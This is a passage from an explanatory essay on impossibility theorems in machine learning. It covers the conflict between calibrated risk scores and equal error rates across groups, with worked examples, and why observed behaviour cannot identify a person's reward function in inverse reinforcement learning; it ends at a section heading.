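# Impossibility theorems in machine learning that constrained real systems

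## What an impossibility theorem claims, and what it means for one to bind

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no system meeting stated conditions can have a stated combination of properties. In 1936, for example, Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Machine learning, in which programs fit their behaviour to data instead of following rules that a person wrote, has its own impossibility theorems. They concern treating groups of people fairly, inferring what a person wants from their behaviour, resisting deliberately altered inputs, memorizing training data, and explaining a model's output.

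Impossibility theorems vary widely in how much they matter to people building systems. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) listed more than forty results relevant to AI, some of which still lacked a rigorous proof. They found that some theorems did not apply widely because they were too specific or rested on unstated assumptions. People have also drawn conclusions about real systems from correct theorems whose conditions did not support them. Other theorems describe conflicts that designers did encounter. Distinguishing these two cases requires some vocabulary and a test.

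### Scores, classifiers and data

Suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will repay. Its files list past borrowers' income, debts and whether they repaid. A learning program uses these files to find a formula, called the model, that turns facts such as income and debts, called features, into a prediction. If the prediction is a number, such as 0.9 for a 90 percent chance of repayment, it is called a score. A classifier gives a verdict instead, and the simplest classifier approves every applicant whose score passes a threshold.

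The program finds its formula using files called the training data. The bank holds back other files as test data and uses the model's accuracy on them to estimate how it will do with new applicants. It keeps the two sets separate because a formula could match the training data perfectly by storing every past borrower's outcome and still be useless for a new applicant.

### The form of the theorem

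The bank's problem contains a small impossibility theorem. Assume that the classifier's verdict depends only on an applicant's file, and that two applicants have identical files although one would repay and the other would default. Then no classifier can both approve everyone who would repay and refuse everyone who would default, because these two applicants get the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them. The bank could meet the first requirement alone by approving everybody, or the second alone by refusing everybody.

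The theorem also has a quantitative version. If a hundred applicants have identical files and ninety of them would repay, the best possible decision is to approve them all, which is wrong for ten. In general, let p(x) be the share of applicants with file x who would repay. The share of these applicants that any classifier gets right, whether it is a simple formula or a large neural network, is at most the larger of p(x) and 1 − p(x). Its overall accuracy therefore cannot exceed the average of that quantity over all applicants.

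Every theorem of this type has the same form: if a system meets conditions C₁ to Cₖ, it lacks at least one of the properties P₁ to Pₘ. Equivalently, any system with all of the properties breaks at least one of the conditions. The second wording is often more useful. If a vendor shows the bank a classifier that never errs, the theorem still holds, and the bank should ask which condition failed. Perhaps the vendor had bought extra information about the applicants, or test files had leaked into the training data.

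Finding the failed condition can be hard, because the list of conditions may be incomplete. Physicists have long faced this problem with what they call no-go theorems. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, analyses such a theorem as a contradiction between a goal (or a well-supported background belief) and what follows from a set of physical assumptions, the mathematics that represents them and the framework of the proof. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved, from five listed conditions, that the symmetries of space and time cannot combine with the internal symmetries of particles except trivially. Research on combining them largely stopped. In the following years three groups with different motives built nontrivial combinations, now called supersymmetry, and their original papers did not mention the theorem. The proof also relied on a sixth, unlisted condition, that a particular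 algebraic structure (a Lie algebra) represents the symmetries, and the three groups had used a more general structure.

### Three ways out

When an impossibility theorem applies to a system, anyone who still wants something from that system can reject a condition, accept an approximation, or change the goal. Dardashti stresses that the theorem alone does not determine which element to give up. People who wanted the same thing for different reasons may reasonably choose differently.

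To reject a condition, the bank could ask applicants for bank statements, so that files that used to look identical no longer do. A less artificial case comes from voting. Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that with at least two voters and at least three options, no procedure can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking while meeting three conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, it lets no single voter dictate the result, and it orders any two options using only how voters rank those two. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch, 2023) discusses this result alongside a case from the mid-1990s, when the US Forest Service had to plan land use in part of the Shoshone National Forest for a proposed oil and gas lease. The oil company, local industries and government units disagreed about the plans. Read at face value, Arrow's theorem implied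 that the Service had no fair way to combine their views.

The Service carried on with participatory planning anyway, and Freeborn and colleagues explain why that was sensible. They compare the theorem's conditions to the dials of a combination lock, and Arrow's result to showing that one setting does not open it. One of his conditions is that voters may rank the options in any order. This seemingly harmless condition was stronger than the case required, because the legally required environmental impact statement put the plans into a natural order. If each party likes a plan less the further it lies from its favourite along that order, and the number of voters is odd, some plan would beat every other in a majority vote.

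Accepting an approximation means replacing a requirement with a weaker version, called a relaxation. The bank, for example, might settle for being wrong about one applicant in ten. How much this helps depends on the theorem and has to be proved separately. A slightly weaker requirement is sometimes easy to meet, but sometimes the conflict survives in approximate form, as it does for the limits on fair risk scores. Raghavan (2024), in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, notes that a score can come close to meeting all the requirements at once only where prediction is close to perfect or the outcome occurs at close to the same rate in each group. A designer who hopes to avoid a theorem's limits by approximation should therefore look for a version of the theorem that covers approximations.

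The goal can also change. The bank could set interest rates by score instead of sorting applicants into good and bad. It could also let the classifier abstain and pass hard files to a loan officer. Raghavan discusses abstention as a way to meet fairness requirements. A classifier can in principle meet them on the cases it decides, even when no classifier could meet them on all cases. But applicants are no better off if the loan officer makes the same mistakes on the files the classifier passed over. The Forest Service needed a plan that the parties would accept and not obstruct, which did not require a complete collective ranking. Changing the goal is an honest way around the theorem, provided that somebody discloses the change.

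### Worst cases and typical cases

A worst-case claim is about the least favourable input that could occur, such as "There is a possible group of applicants on whom this score fails." A typical-case claim is about the kind of inputs that do occur, such as "This score misjudges one in ten of the people who apply to this bank." Many impossibility theorems are worst-case claims, and readers easily mistake them for typical-case claims.

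The standard cautionary tale is the simplex method, a procedure from the 1940s for finding the best allocation of resources under linear constraints. Victor Klee and George Minty showed in 1972 that on contrived problems its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Yet *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis* (Roughgarden, 2019) recounts that it routinely solves problems with millions of variables, and that the first method with a good worst-case guarantee cannot compete with it in practice. Clustering, or sorting data points into natural groups, shows the same gap. Almost every version of the task is NP-hard, which means that a method fast on every input would also yield fast methods for a huge family of problems for which nobody has one. Simple programs nevertheless do it well every day. Roughgarden gives a partial explanation. Several common versions have provably fast methods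 when the data have groups so clear that the best grouping stays the same even if each distance between points is stretched by any factor up to two.

Turing's theorem also concerns only methods that must answer correctly for every program, so it does not rule out a tool that answers for many programs and gives up on the rest. In *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?*, Lipton (2009) listed the halting problem among impossibility proofs that turned out "not so impossible", and blamed assumptions that did not hold.

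Worst-case theorems still matter when an opponent is searching for the worst case, because the system will then encounter it. Ordinary applicants do not arrange their files to defeat the bank's model, but a fraudster might submit one altered application after another until one is approved.

### The signs of a binding limit

A proved limit binds when it forces designers of real systems to give something up or change the problem. Whether a limit binds is an empirical question that the proof alone can't settle. Three observable signs count as evidence that it does.

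1. *The predicted conflict appears in measurements of real systems.* The bank's records should show errors of the kind and roughly the size that the theorem implies. Klee and Minty's result fails here, since people who run the simplex method hardly ever see exponential running times.
2. *Effort and scale do not remove the conflict.* If a larger model, more data of the same kind or five more years of engineering make the trouble go away, the trouble was immaturity. A bank with ninety repayers and ten defaulters behind one file will go on making ten mistakes in a hundred whatever computer it buys. (Limits that come from a shortage of computing time, as opposed to a shortage of information, need more care on this point.)
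3. *Designers who escape pay an identifiable price.* The bank that demands bank statements spends money on collecting them and intrudes on its customers. If it escaped at no cost in accuracy, money, privacy or anything else it cared about, the theorem did not constrain it much.

A limit can show some of these signs without the others. A conflict may appear in measurements and then shrink with scale, or it may persist but have so little effect that no one minds. The third sign means little without the first, because engineers accept losses for many reasons unrelated to theorems. Each later section checks its own theorem for these signs, and the evidence that a limit binds is much stronger when it shows all three than when it shows only one.

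### Proofs, experiments and deployed systems

Evidence about the signs comes from proofs, from controlled experiments and benchmarks, and from watching systems in use.

A proof covers every system that meets its conditions, including systems nobody has built yet, which no amount of testing can do. Raghavan points out that the fairness theorems apply to a human judge as much as to an algorithm, because they concern risk predictions however they are made. But a proof cannot show that its conditions hold in the world. The bank theorem applies only if a repayer and a defaulter have identical files, and a bank that records fifty facts about each person may have no such pair. The quantitative version could still apply, with p(x) as a probability of repayment, but the bank would have to estimate those probabilities from data.

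Experts also make mistakes about this. In 1932 John von Neumann published what he took to be a proof that no hidden-variable theory could complete quantum mechanics. Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that one of his formal assumptions was equivalent to the thesis he wanted to prove. According to Dardashti, physicists kept treating the proof as an impossibility result for some thirty years, until John Bell argued in 1966 that it did not justify von Neumann's informal conclusion. Scholars still disagree about what von Neumann meant to claim.

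Experiments can measure the size of a conflict and change one thing at a time, for instance by training the same model with and without a particular file. A benchmark is the public form of such a test. As Hardt (2025) describes it in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, researchers may do anything they like with the training set, then compete on the test set. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), beating the best previous result on a relevant benchmark has become the main way to justify a new method.

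A benchmark cannot show that failure was unavoidable. Early programs made errors on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits once used to test new methods, but no theorem made those errors inevitable, and programs now read nearly all of the digits correctly. Success on a benchmark also calls for caution. Hardt warns that researchers may build models that exploit quirks of the test data, and that results often fail to carry over to the world outside. Researchers learn most about a theorem by measuring a number, or a pattern across models of different sizes, that the theorem predicted.

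Observing deployed systems shows what organizations gave up and who bore the loss, which a laboratory experiment cannot show. It also exposes conditions that controlled experiments take for granted. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that designers treat many automated decision systems as prediction problems, learning patterns from a sample and applying them to individuals from the same population, even though these systems are policy interventions when in use. The bank's model is an example. When the bank refuses an applicant, it cannot find out whether that person would have repaid, and when it charges a borrower a high interest rate because of a low score, the rate itself may cause the borrower to default.

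The record of a deployed system is rarely enough to identify what caused a result, because the model, the law, the quality of the data and the habits of the staff all affect it at once, and companies publish only part of what they know. If a bank's error rates differ between two groups of customers, the cause could be a mathematical conflict that no bank could avoid or a badly kept database. To tell which, an investigator has to check whether the bank's own figures meet the theorem's conditions and whether the difference remains after the database is repaired.

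## Why calibrated scores and equal error rates cannot both hold

American courts use risk scores to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. In 2016, in a public dispute over one such score, COMPAS, critics and defenders applied different standards of fairness and reached opposite conclusions. Within months, researchers proved that an imperfect score generally cannot meet both standards if the groups it covers reoffend at different rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces this conflict to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that they could not all hold at once.

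### Error rates and the meaning of a flag

Suppose a tool flags some defendants in a group as high risk, and later records show who reoffended. Each defendant falls into one of four cells: reoffenders the tool flagged, reoffenders it missed, non-reoffenders it flagged, and non-reoffenders it did not flag. The base rate, p, is the share of the group who reoffend. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom it misses. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

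Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that any three of these numbers fix the fourth. In a group of n people, pn reoffend, and the tool catches (1 − FNR)pn of them. For each reoffender it catches, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV non-reoffenders. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)n non-reoffenders gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

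If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are the same for both groups. Their false positive rates must then differ in proportion to p/(1 − p), the odds of reoffending. The table shows this calculation for two groups with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
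| Reoffenders missed | 200 | 120 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Non-reoffenders not flagged | 300 | 580 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 ≈ 17% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a non-reoffender in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group B. The designer can equalize the false positive rates, but another measure then becomes unequal. Lowering group A's rate to 17 percent at the same PPV would mean missing 74 percent of its reoffenders. Raising group B's rate to 40 percent at the same FNR would mean flagging 280 of its non-reoffenders alongside the 180 reoffenders, which would lower its PPV to 39 percent.

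Matsui Smola and Smola state the two exceptions exactly: a tool with no false positives, and a tool that catches no reoffenders. The first does not require perfect prediction. A tool that flags only people who are certain to reoffend qualifies even if it misses most reoffenders, provided it misses the same share in each group.

Chouldechova's identity applies to flags, but many tools produce scores. A score is calibrated if, in every group, a share s of the people with a score of s have the outcome. Calibration does not guarantee equal PPV. The first version of the paper, Chouldechova (2016), treated it as if it did, and the 2017 version corrects this. Suppose a court flags everyone with a score above 0.5, and the flagged people all have scores of 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other. Even if the score is perfectly calibrated, the PPV is 90 percent in the first group and 60 percent in the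 second. Ruling out calibrated scores with equal error rates therefore takes a proof separate from the identity.

### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, supplied that proof. They considered three conditions:

1. The score is calibrated within each group.
2. People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
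3. People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

Each condition is appealing. If calibration fails, a judge who sees the same score for two people from different groups has a reason to treat them differently. If the second condition fails, non-reoffenders in one group get higher scores than those in the other, though they have done nothing to deserve them. The second and third conditions, which the paper calls balance, apply the idea of equal error rates to scores instead of flags.

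The proof is short. Take one group with base rate p, and let x be the average score of its members without the outcome and y the average score of those with it. If the score is calibrated, 70 percent of the people with a score of 0.7 reoffend, so their scores add up to the number of reoffenders among them. The same is true at every other score, so the average score of the whole group is p. That average is also (1 − p)x + py. Setting the two equal and solving for x gives

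x = (1 − y)p/(1 − p).

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, so do the values of p/(1 − p), and the equation can hold for both groups only if y = 1 and x = 0. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, everyone with the outcome must then have a score of 1 and everyone without it a score of 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two groups have the same equation and the conflict disappears. Even a useless score that gives everyone the value p then meets all three conditions.

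Kleinberg and colleagues' proof holds even if the designer knows the true share of reoffenders for every possible file, so more records of the same kind or a larger model cannot remove the conflict. Only new facts that better separate future reoffenders from everyone else can reduce it. The proof also applies outside crime. If more women than men carry a disease, any imperfect estimate of the risk of being a carrier must be miscalibrated for at least one sex, give male and female carriers different average scores, or give male and female non-carriers different average scores.

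The proof also uses only one consequence of calibration, that each group's average score equals its base rate. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that an even weaker condition, base rate tracking, still conflicts with equal error rates outside trivial cases. Base rate tracking, which some philosophers had proposed as a replacement for calibration, requires only that the average score miss the base rate by the same amount in both groups, so a score that is ten points too high for everyone would pass.

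### How much imbalance a gap in base rates causes

Few designers need exact equality, so in practice the size of the conflict matters more than its existence. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem. If all three conditions hold to within a factor of 1 ± ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or the average score of people with the outcome is at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups. Here f(ε) is the larger of √ε and √ε(3√ε + 3/4). For a tolerance of 1 percent, f is about 0.1, which is a serious restriction. For a tolerance of 5 percent, f is about 0.32, so the theorem sets no minimum accuracy for two groups whose base rates differ by 30 points.

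Matsui Smola and Smola later found an exact relation. For a calibrated score and groups A and B,

(p_A − p_B) × [1 − (y_A − x_A)] = p_B(y_A − y_B) + (1 − p_B)(x_A − x_B).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the two imbalances. The left-hand side is the gap in base rates times the score's error, measured by how far the score falls short of completely separating reoffenders from non-reoffenders. Suppose the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3, and in group A reoffenders have an average score of 0.7 and non-reoffenders 0.3. The average imbalance must then be 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 points on a 100-point scale. If the base rates differed by only three points, the average imbalance would be under two points, and hardly anyone would notice.

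Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived a related equation that also counts miscalibration. They assume only that the score is calibrated for the population as a whole. Under that assumption, a weighted sum of the miscalibration within groups and the imbalance between groups equals the score's mean squared error times a measure of how differently the groups are represented among people with and without the outcome. So a fairness method that leaves accuracy unchanged can only exchange one kind of unfairness for another, and one that lowers accuracy increases the total. However, unfairness in opposite directions can cancel out in this total.

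Elzayn and Goldin tested this on benchmark data, including court records. As they gave their models more features, error and total unfairness fell together, close to the predicted line. This fit was expected, because the equation is arithmetic and they had recalibrated the models. The more informative result was that standard fairness methods tended to lower one measure of unfairness while raising both another measure and the total.

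Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Possibility of Fairness* that FPR, FNR and PPV can often be made nearly equal across groups, and that practitioners are usually content with differences of a few percentage points. When they allowed a margin of five points, they found solutions for many cases with base-rate gaps of up to ten points, and for some with gaps of around twenty. They also tested five real datasets covering exams, loans, diabetes, employment and other outcomes. In 29 of 32 combinations of an outcome and a sensitive attribute, an optimizer found a list of people, at one or more list lengths, that met all three requirements without lowering the PPV.

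This qualification agrees with the exact relation, in which the imbalance is small when base rates are close and predictions are accurate. It helps less when base rates are far apart and predictions are mediocre. In the example of groups A and B, letting PPV and FNR each differ by five points reduces the gap in false positive rates from 23 points to about 12. A more accurate tool could keep all three differences within five points. With a PPV of 85 percent and an FNR of 25 percent in group A, and 80 and 20 percent in group B, the false positive rates are about 13 and 9 percent.

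The experiment also has two weaknesses as a guide to practice. First, the optimizer chose its lists using the true outcomes, so it showed only that fair selections exist. A model that must predict the outcomes may not find them, and Bell and colleagues leave open how to train one that does. Second, short lists make a five-point margin easy to meet, because a tool that flags few people has a low false positive rate in every group. Rates of 1 and 4 percent would pass, even though non-reoffenders in one group would be four times as likely to be flagged.

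### What designers can keep, and at what price

A designer who insists on calibration can still satisfy one of the two balance conditions. As Elzayn and Goldin recount, Geoff Pleiss and colleagues worked out in 2017 how the two kinds of error trade off when calibration must hold exactly. The designer withholds information about some members of the group with the better predictions. Suppose reoffenders have an average score of 0.7 in group A and 0.6 in group B. The designer picks half of group A at random and gives them all a score of 0.5, their group's base rate. The score is still calibrated, because half of these people do reoffend, and the average for group A's reoffenders drops to 0.6. But half of group A now has a score that ignores their individual records, and the gap between the average scores of non-reoffenders in the two groups grows from 0.13 to 0.23.

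A designer who gives up calibration can equalize both error rates. Matsui Smola and Smola computed the best rules of this kind on two income datasets and one dataset of court records, using thresholds drawn at random separately for each group. In all 30 tests, the equalized rule did as well on the harder-to-predict group as the best threshold rule for that group alone. It did worse than the best threshold rule for the other group, because it could not use that group's greater predictability.

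The criteria can also be divided between two stages, with calibration required of the scores and equal error rates required of the decisions. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) describes a result by Claire Lazar Reich and Suhas Vijaykumar, who showed when a calibrated score can lead to yes-or-no decisions with equal error rates. This result is consistent with both theorems. The scores remain calibrated, but by Chouldechova's identity, a flag is more reliable in one group than in the other, outside the exceptions.

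Penn and Patty reject the assumption that base rates are fixed. In their model, people decide whether to comply with a rule partly according to how the institution will classify them and the consequences of that classification. The institution first randomizes some decisions to equalize the error rates. It then adjusts the stakes, such as the size of a fine or benefit, until both groups comply at the same rate, which allows both criteria to hold. The same decision may then carry a larger fine for one group than for the other, although Penn and Patty find a broad set of circumstances in which equal stakes also work. The result is theoretical, and it requires incentives that change people's behavior, because base rates don't change if people only learn to appear compliant.

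Finally, both theorems assume a yes-or-no outcome. Elzayn and Goldin give a counterexample for outcomes that vary by degree, such as the fraction of a loan that a borrower repays. Suppose every fraction is equally common overall, and the score is 0.75 for borrowers who will repay more than half and 0.25 for the rest. One group has more members in the upper half, but within each half the two groups have the same distribution of repayments. The score is then calibrated in both groups, and borrowers who repay the same fraction always get the same score, even though prediction is far from perfect and the groups' average repayments differ. However, the impossibility returns if one group's share rises or falls steadily with the outcome and the average score never changes faster than the outcome does. The counterexample violates the second condition because its score jumps at the halfway point.

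### Do unequal error rates show unfairness?

The theorems rule out a combination of properties, but they leave open whether a fair tool needs all of them. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argue that error rates are a poor measure of bias because they depend on how risk is distributed within a group. For example, a tool could measure everyone's true risk exactly and flag anyone above 50 percent. In one group, half the members have a risk of 60 percent and half a risk of 20 percent. In another, everyone has a risk of 40 percent. Both base rates are 40 percent, and the tool applies the same rule to everyone, yet it flags a third of the non-reoffenders in the first group and none in the second. To equalize these rates, a court would have to treat people with the same risk differently, or move the threshold for everyone and make worse decisions. *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood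 ratios* (2025) makes the general point that when scores have the same meaning in two groups, differences in error rates follow from differences in the score distributions.

This is a good reason not to treat unequal error rates as proof of bias. But the distribution of scores also depends on what the designer chose to record. The second group might be exactly like the first, except that its files contain nothing useful, so everyone in it gets the average score of 40 percent, which would also be perfectly calibrated. Checking calibration would not reveal the missing information, whereas the difference in error rates would give an auditor a reason to investigate. More generally, Matsui Smola and Smola proved that a system can pass any finite checklist of such criteria and still leave differences between groups that the checklist does not detect.

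The consequences of errors also matter, whatever caused the errors. Chouldechova considers a policy under which flagged defendants get a longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the groups' average sentences differ by the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the extra time is ten months and the false positive rates are 40 percent in group A and 17 percent in group B, non-reoffenders in group A serve about 2.3 months more on average than those in group B.

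In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argued that of the usual statistical criteria, only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness. Hedden imagines people who each carry a coin with a known bias, and a program that predicts heads or tails for each person from that person's coin alone. This seems perfectly fair. Yet if the people are divided between two rooms with different mixes of coins, the program can violate every one of the criteria except calibration.

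If Hedden is right, the theorems are still true but matter little to designers, because fairness never required the properties they must give up. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a reply disputing whether the coin example applies to most machine learning. The program in the example needs data only about the person whose coin it is, while most machine learning predicts what one person will do from records of similar people. A criterion that is unnecessary for fairness in the example might still be necessary when predictions rely on other people's records. The reply does not establish that fairness requires equal error rates, only that the example leaves the question undecided for most real systems.

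Other researchers have looked for a substitute for calibration that is compatible with equal error rates. Stewart and colleagues showed that one candidate, base rate tracking, fails. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes another weakening of calibration, called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies Spanning, and Spanning is compatible with equal error rates outside trivial cases. But because it is weaker than calibration, a judge who relies on it can't be sure that a score of 0.7 means a 70 percent risk in every group.

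## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants

The designer of a risk score at least knows what it should predict, because court records show whether a defendant was arrested again. No record shows what a person wants, so a program meant to serve people's wishes has to infer them, often from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two fields that study this inference, econometrics and machine learning. Engineers need to infer goals because for many tasks nobody can write the goal down. In chess a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but there is no such formula for scrambling an egg.

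The observer tries to infer a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. The standard model assumes that people pursue their total reward over time and multiply rewards by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. A person's policy specifies what they do in every situation. The theorems below make the generous assumption that the observer knows the whole policy. They concern identifiability, which means whether unlimited data of this kind would single out one reward function.

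### Many rewards for one rational agent

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They worked out every reward function for which a given policy is optimal, and found that the set includes useless ones. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. A reward of one point for whatever the person does, and nothing for anything else, makes only the observed policy optimal.

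Some noise in the choices helps. A perfectly rational agent reveals only which action is best, while an agent who picks better actions more often, but not always, also reveals by how much they are better. In the usual model, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value, meaning its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Even then, the data leave a gap. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 a result that Kang (2026) restates in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*. Two reward functions produce the same noisy policy in a known environment, with a known discount factor, exactly when they differ by a term of the form

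Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)],

where s is the present situation, s′ the next one, E the average over what may happen, and Φ any bounded function of the situation.

Suppose a woman at home can stay in or walk to a café, and let Φ be 10 at the café and 0 at home. The extra term adds 10 points for each period she spends at the café and subtracts 10γ points for each action that leads there. When she considers the walk, the 10 points are one step away, so she discounts them to 10γ, which exactly cancels the 10γ subtracted for walking. Someone who likes the café and dislikes the walk by these amounts therefore behaves like someone who cares about neither.

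The two people behave differently when the environment changes. If the café starts turning away half its visitors, the first person still has to walk the whole way for half the expected benefit, and so goes less often, while the second goes as often as before. Economists face this problem whenever they predict the effect of a policy that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been very high and has varied little. Past behaviour alone is little guide to what a cut would do, so researchers estimated car owners' preferences and used them to simulate the cut.

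Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain the size of the gap by counting. With n situations and k possible actions in each, there are nk rewards to find. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation add up to one. That leaves n unknowns, one per situation, so an observer can assign any long-run value to each situation, and exactly one reward function will then fit the policy.

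Econometricians usually resolve this ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward for one action in each situation. In his 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, for example, John Rust specified the cost of replacement in advance. Kang describes the assumption as a mere normalization, because it does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because if it is wrong, the model will still fit the observed behaviour perfectly but may mispredict behaviour under new conditions. The café example shows that both descriptions are fair, because the assumption is harmless as long as the environment stays the same.

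The other remedy is to watch the same person in a different environment. Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments, or two discount factors, can determine the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect the person's choices. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that if the observer can choose the environments, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations.

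Watching a person for longer in the same environment does not help, for the same reason that the bank's classifier could not separate two applicants with identical files. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that if two possible worlds produce identical records but require different actions, any procedure that uses only the record is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

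### When the person may make mistakes

So far the observer has known how the person turns wants into actions. Suppose instead that someone picks A over B 73 percent of the time, and that the observer assumes only the noisy-choice rule

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−b × gap)).

The gap is how much more the person wants A than B, and b is how reliably their choices follow their wants. At b = 0 they are equally likely to pick either option, and at a negative b they usually pick the one they want less. Every row of the table gives the same probability, 73.1 percent.

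| b | Gap | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Wants A and chooses somewhat carelessly |
| 2 | 0.5 | Wants A half as much and chooses more carefully |
| −1 | −1 | Wants B and usually fails to choose it |

Only the product of b and the gap affects the probability, so observing a million more choices would make the estimate of 73.1 percent more precise but would not help tell the rows apart. The first two rows differ only in scale. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) describes this ambiguity in models of travel, where a rescaled reward fits equally well if the noise is rescaled to match. The ambiguity hardly matters when a program chooses between A and B for one person, but it matters a great deal when the program must weigh that person's wishes against someone else's.

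The third row is more serious because it reverses the preference, but it is still plausible. A smoker who wants to quit but lights up on 73 percent of occasions fits it well. The table also leaves out some explanations. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that a fully rational person whose two competing standards rank the options in opposite ways will, when forced to choose, look like a noisy chooser with a single standard.

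Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this ambiguity is general. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, the map from what the person wants to what they do, including their biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that makes the two compatible. The proof uses the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. So without assumptions about the planner, behaviour cannot rule out any reward function.

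Three compatible pairs exist for any policy, however sensible or foolish:

- An indifferent planner, which produces this policy whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere.
- A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of one point for whatever the person does.
- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a penalty of one point for whatever the person does.

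Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. In the first, the person wants nothing; in the second, everything they do succeeds; and in the third, everything they do fails. Observing the person in new environments, which helped with rational agents, need not help here, because the same pairs can be constructed for a policy that covers every environment.

Even a cautious assistant cannot find a course of action that is tolerable whatever the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is how much less reward a course of action earns than the best possible one. For anything the assistant does, some reward function gives it at least half the largest regret that any behaviour could have under any reward function. This is a worst-case bound, and the reward function that attains it may be one that no human has ever had.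 But to dismiss the bound for that reason, the assistant needs to know something about human wants that it did not learn from the person's behaviour.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. This preference is also the usual way around the "no free lunch" theorems about learning, which a later section discusses. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it fails for inferring what a person wants from their behaviour. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair.

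Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy in one short step, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few lines of code can also turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. In the greedy pair, for example, the reward gives a point to whatever action the policy takes, and the planner picks the action with the most points. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

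The same reasoning applies to reversed preferences. If the correct reward is negated and the correct planner is changed to undo the negation before using it, the new pair produces the same behaviour and needs only a slightly longer program. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a description people would accept as reasonable is probably much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to state the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they offered for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. What counts as a mistake also varies between cultures, and sometimes with the order of the questions. This claim about complexity is a conjecture supported by informal evidence, because defining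 "reasonable" precisely would come close to solving the whole problem. The result about reversed preferences does not depend on this conjecture.

One objection is that program length depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the correct pair has the one-character program "0" and every other pair needs a very long one. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their result to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, are short. This restriction barely weakens the result, because designing the special language would require already knowing the correct pair. Other measures of simplicity also fail to single out the correct pair. Counting running time as well as length still leaves degenerate pairs near the minimum complexity. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes the three standard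 pairs, but not a mixture that uses one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

### Small errors in the assumed planner

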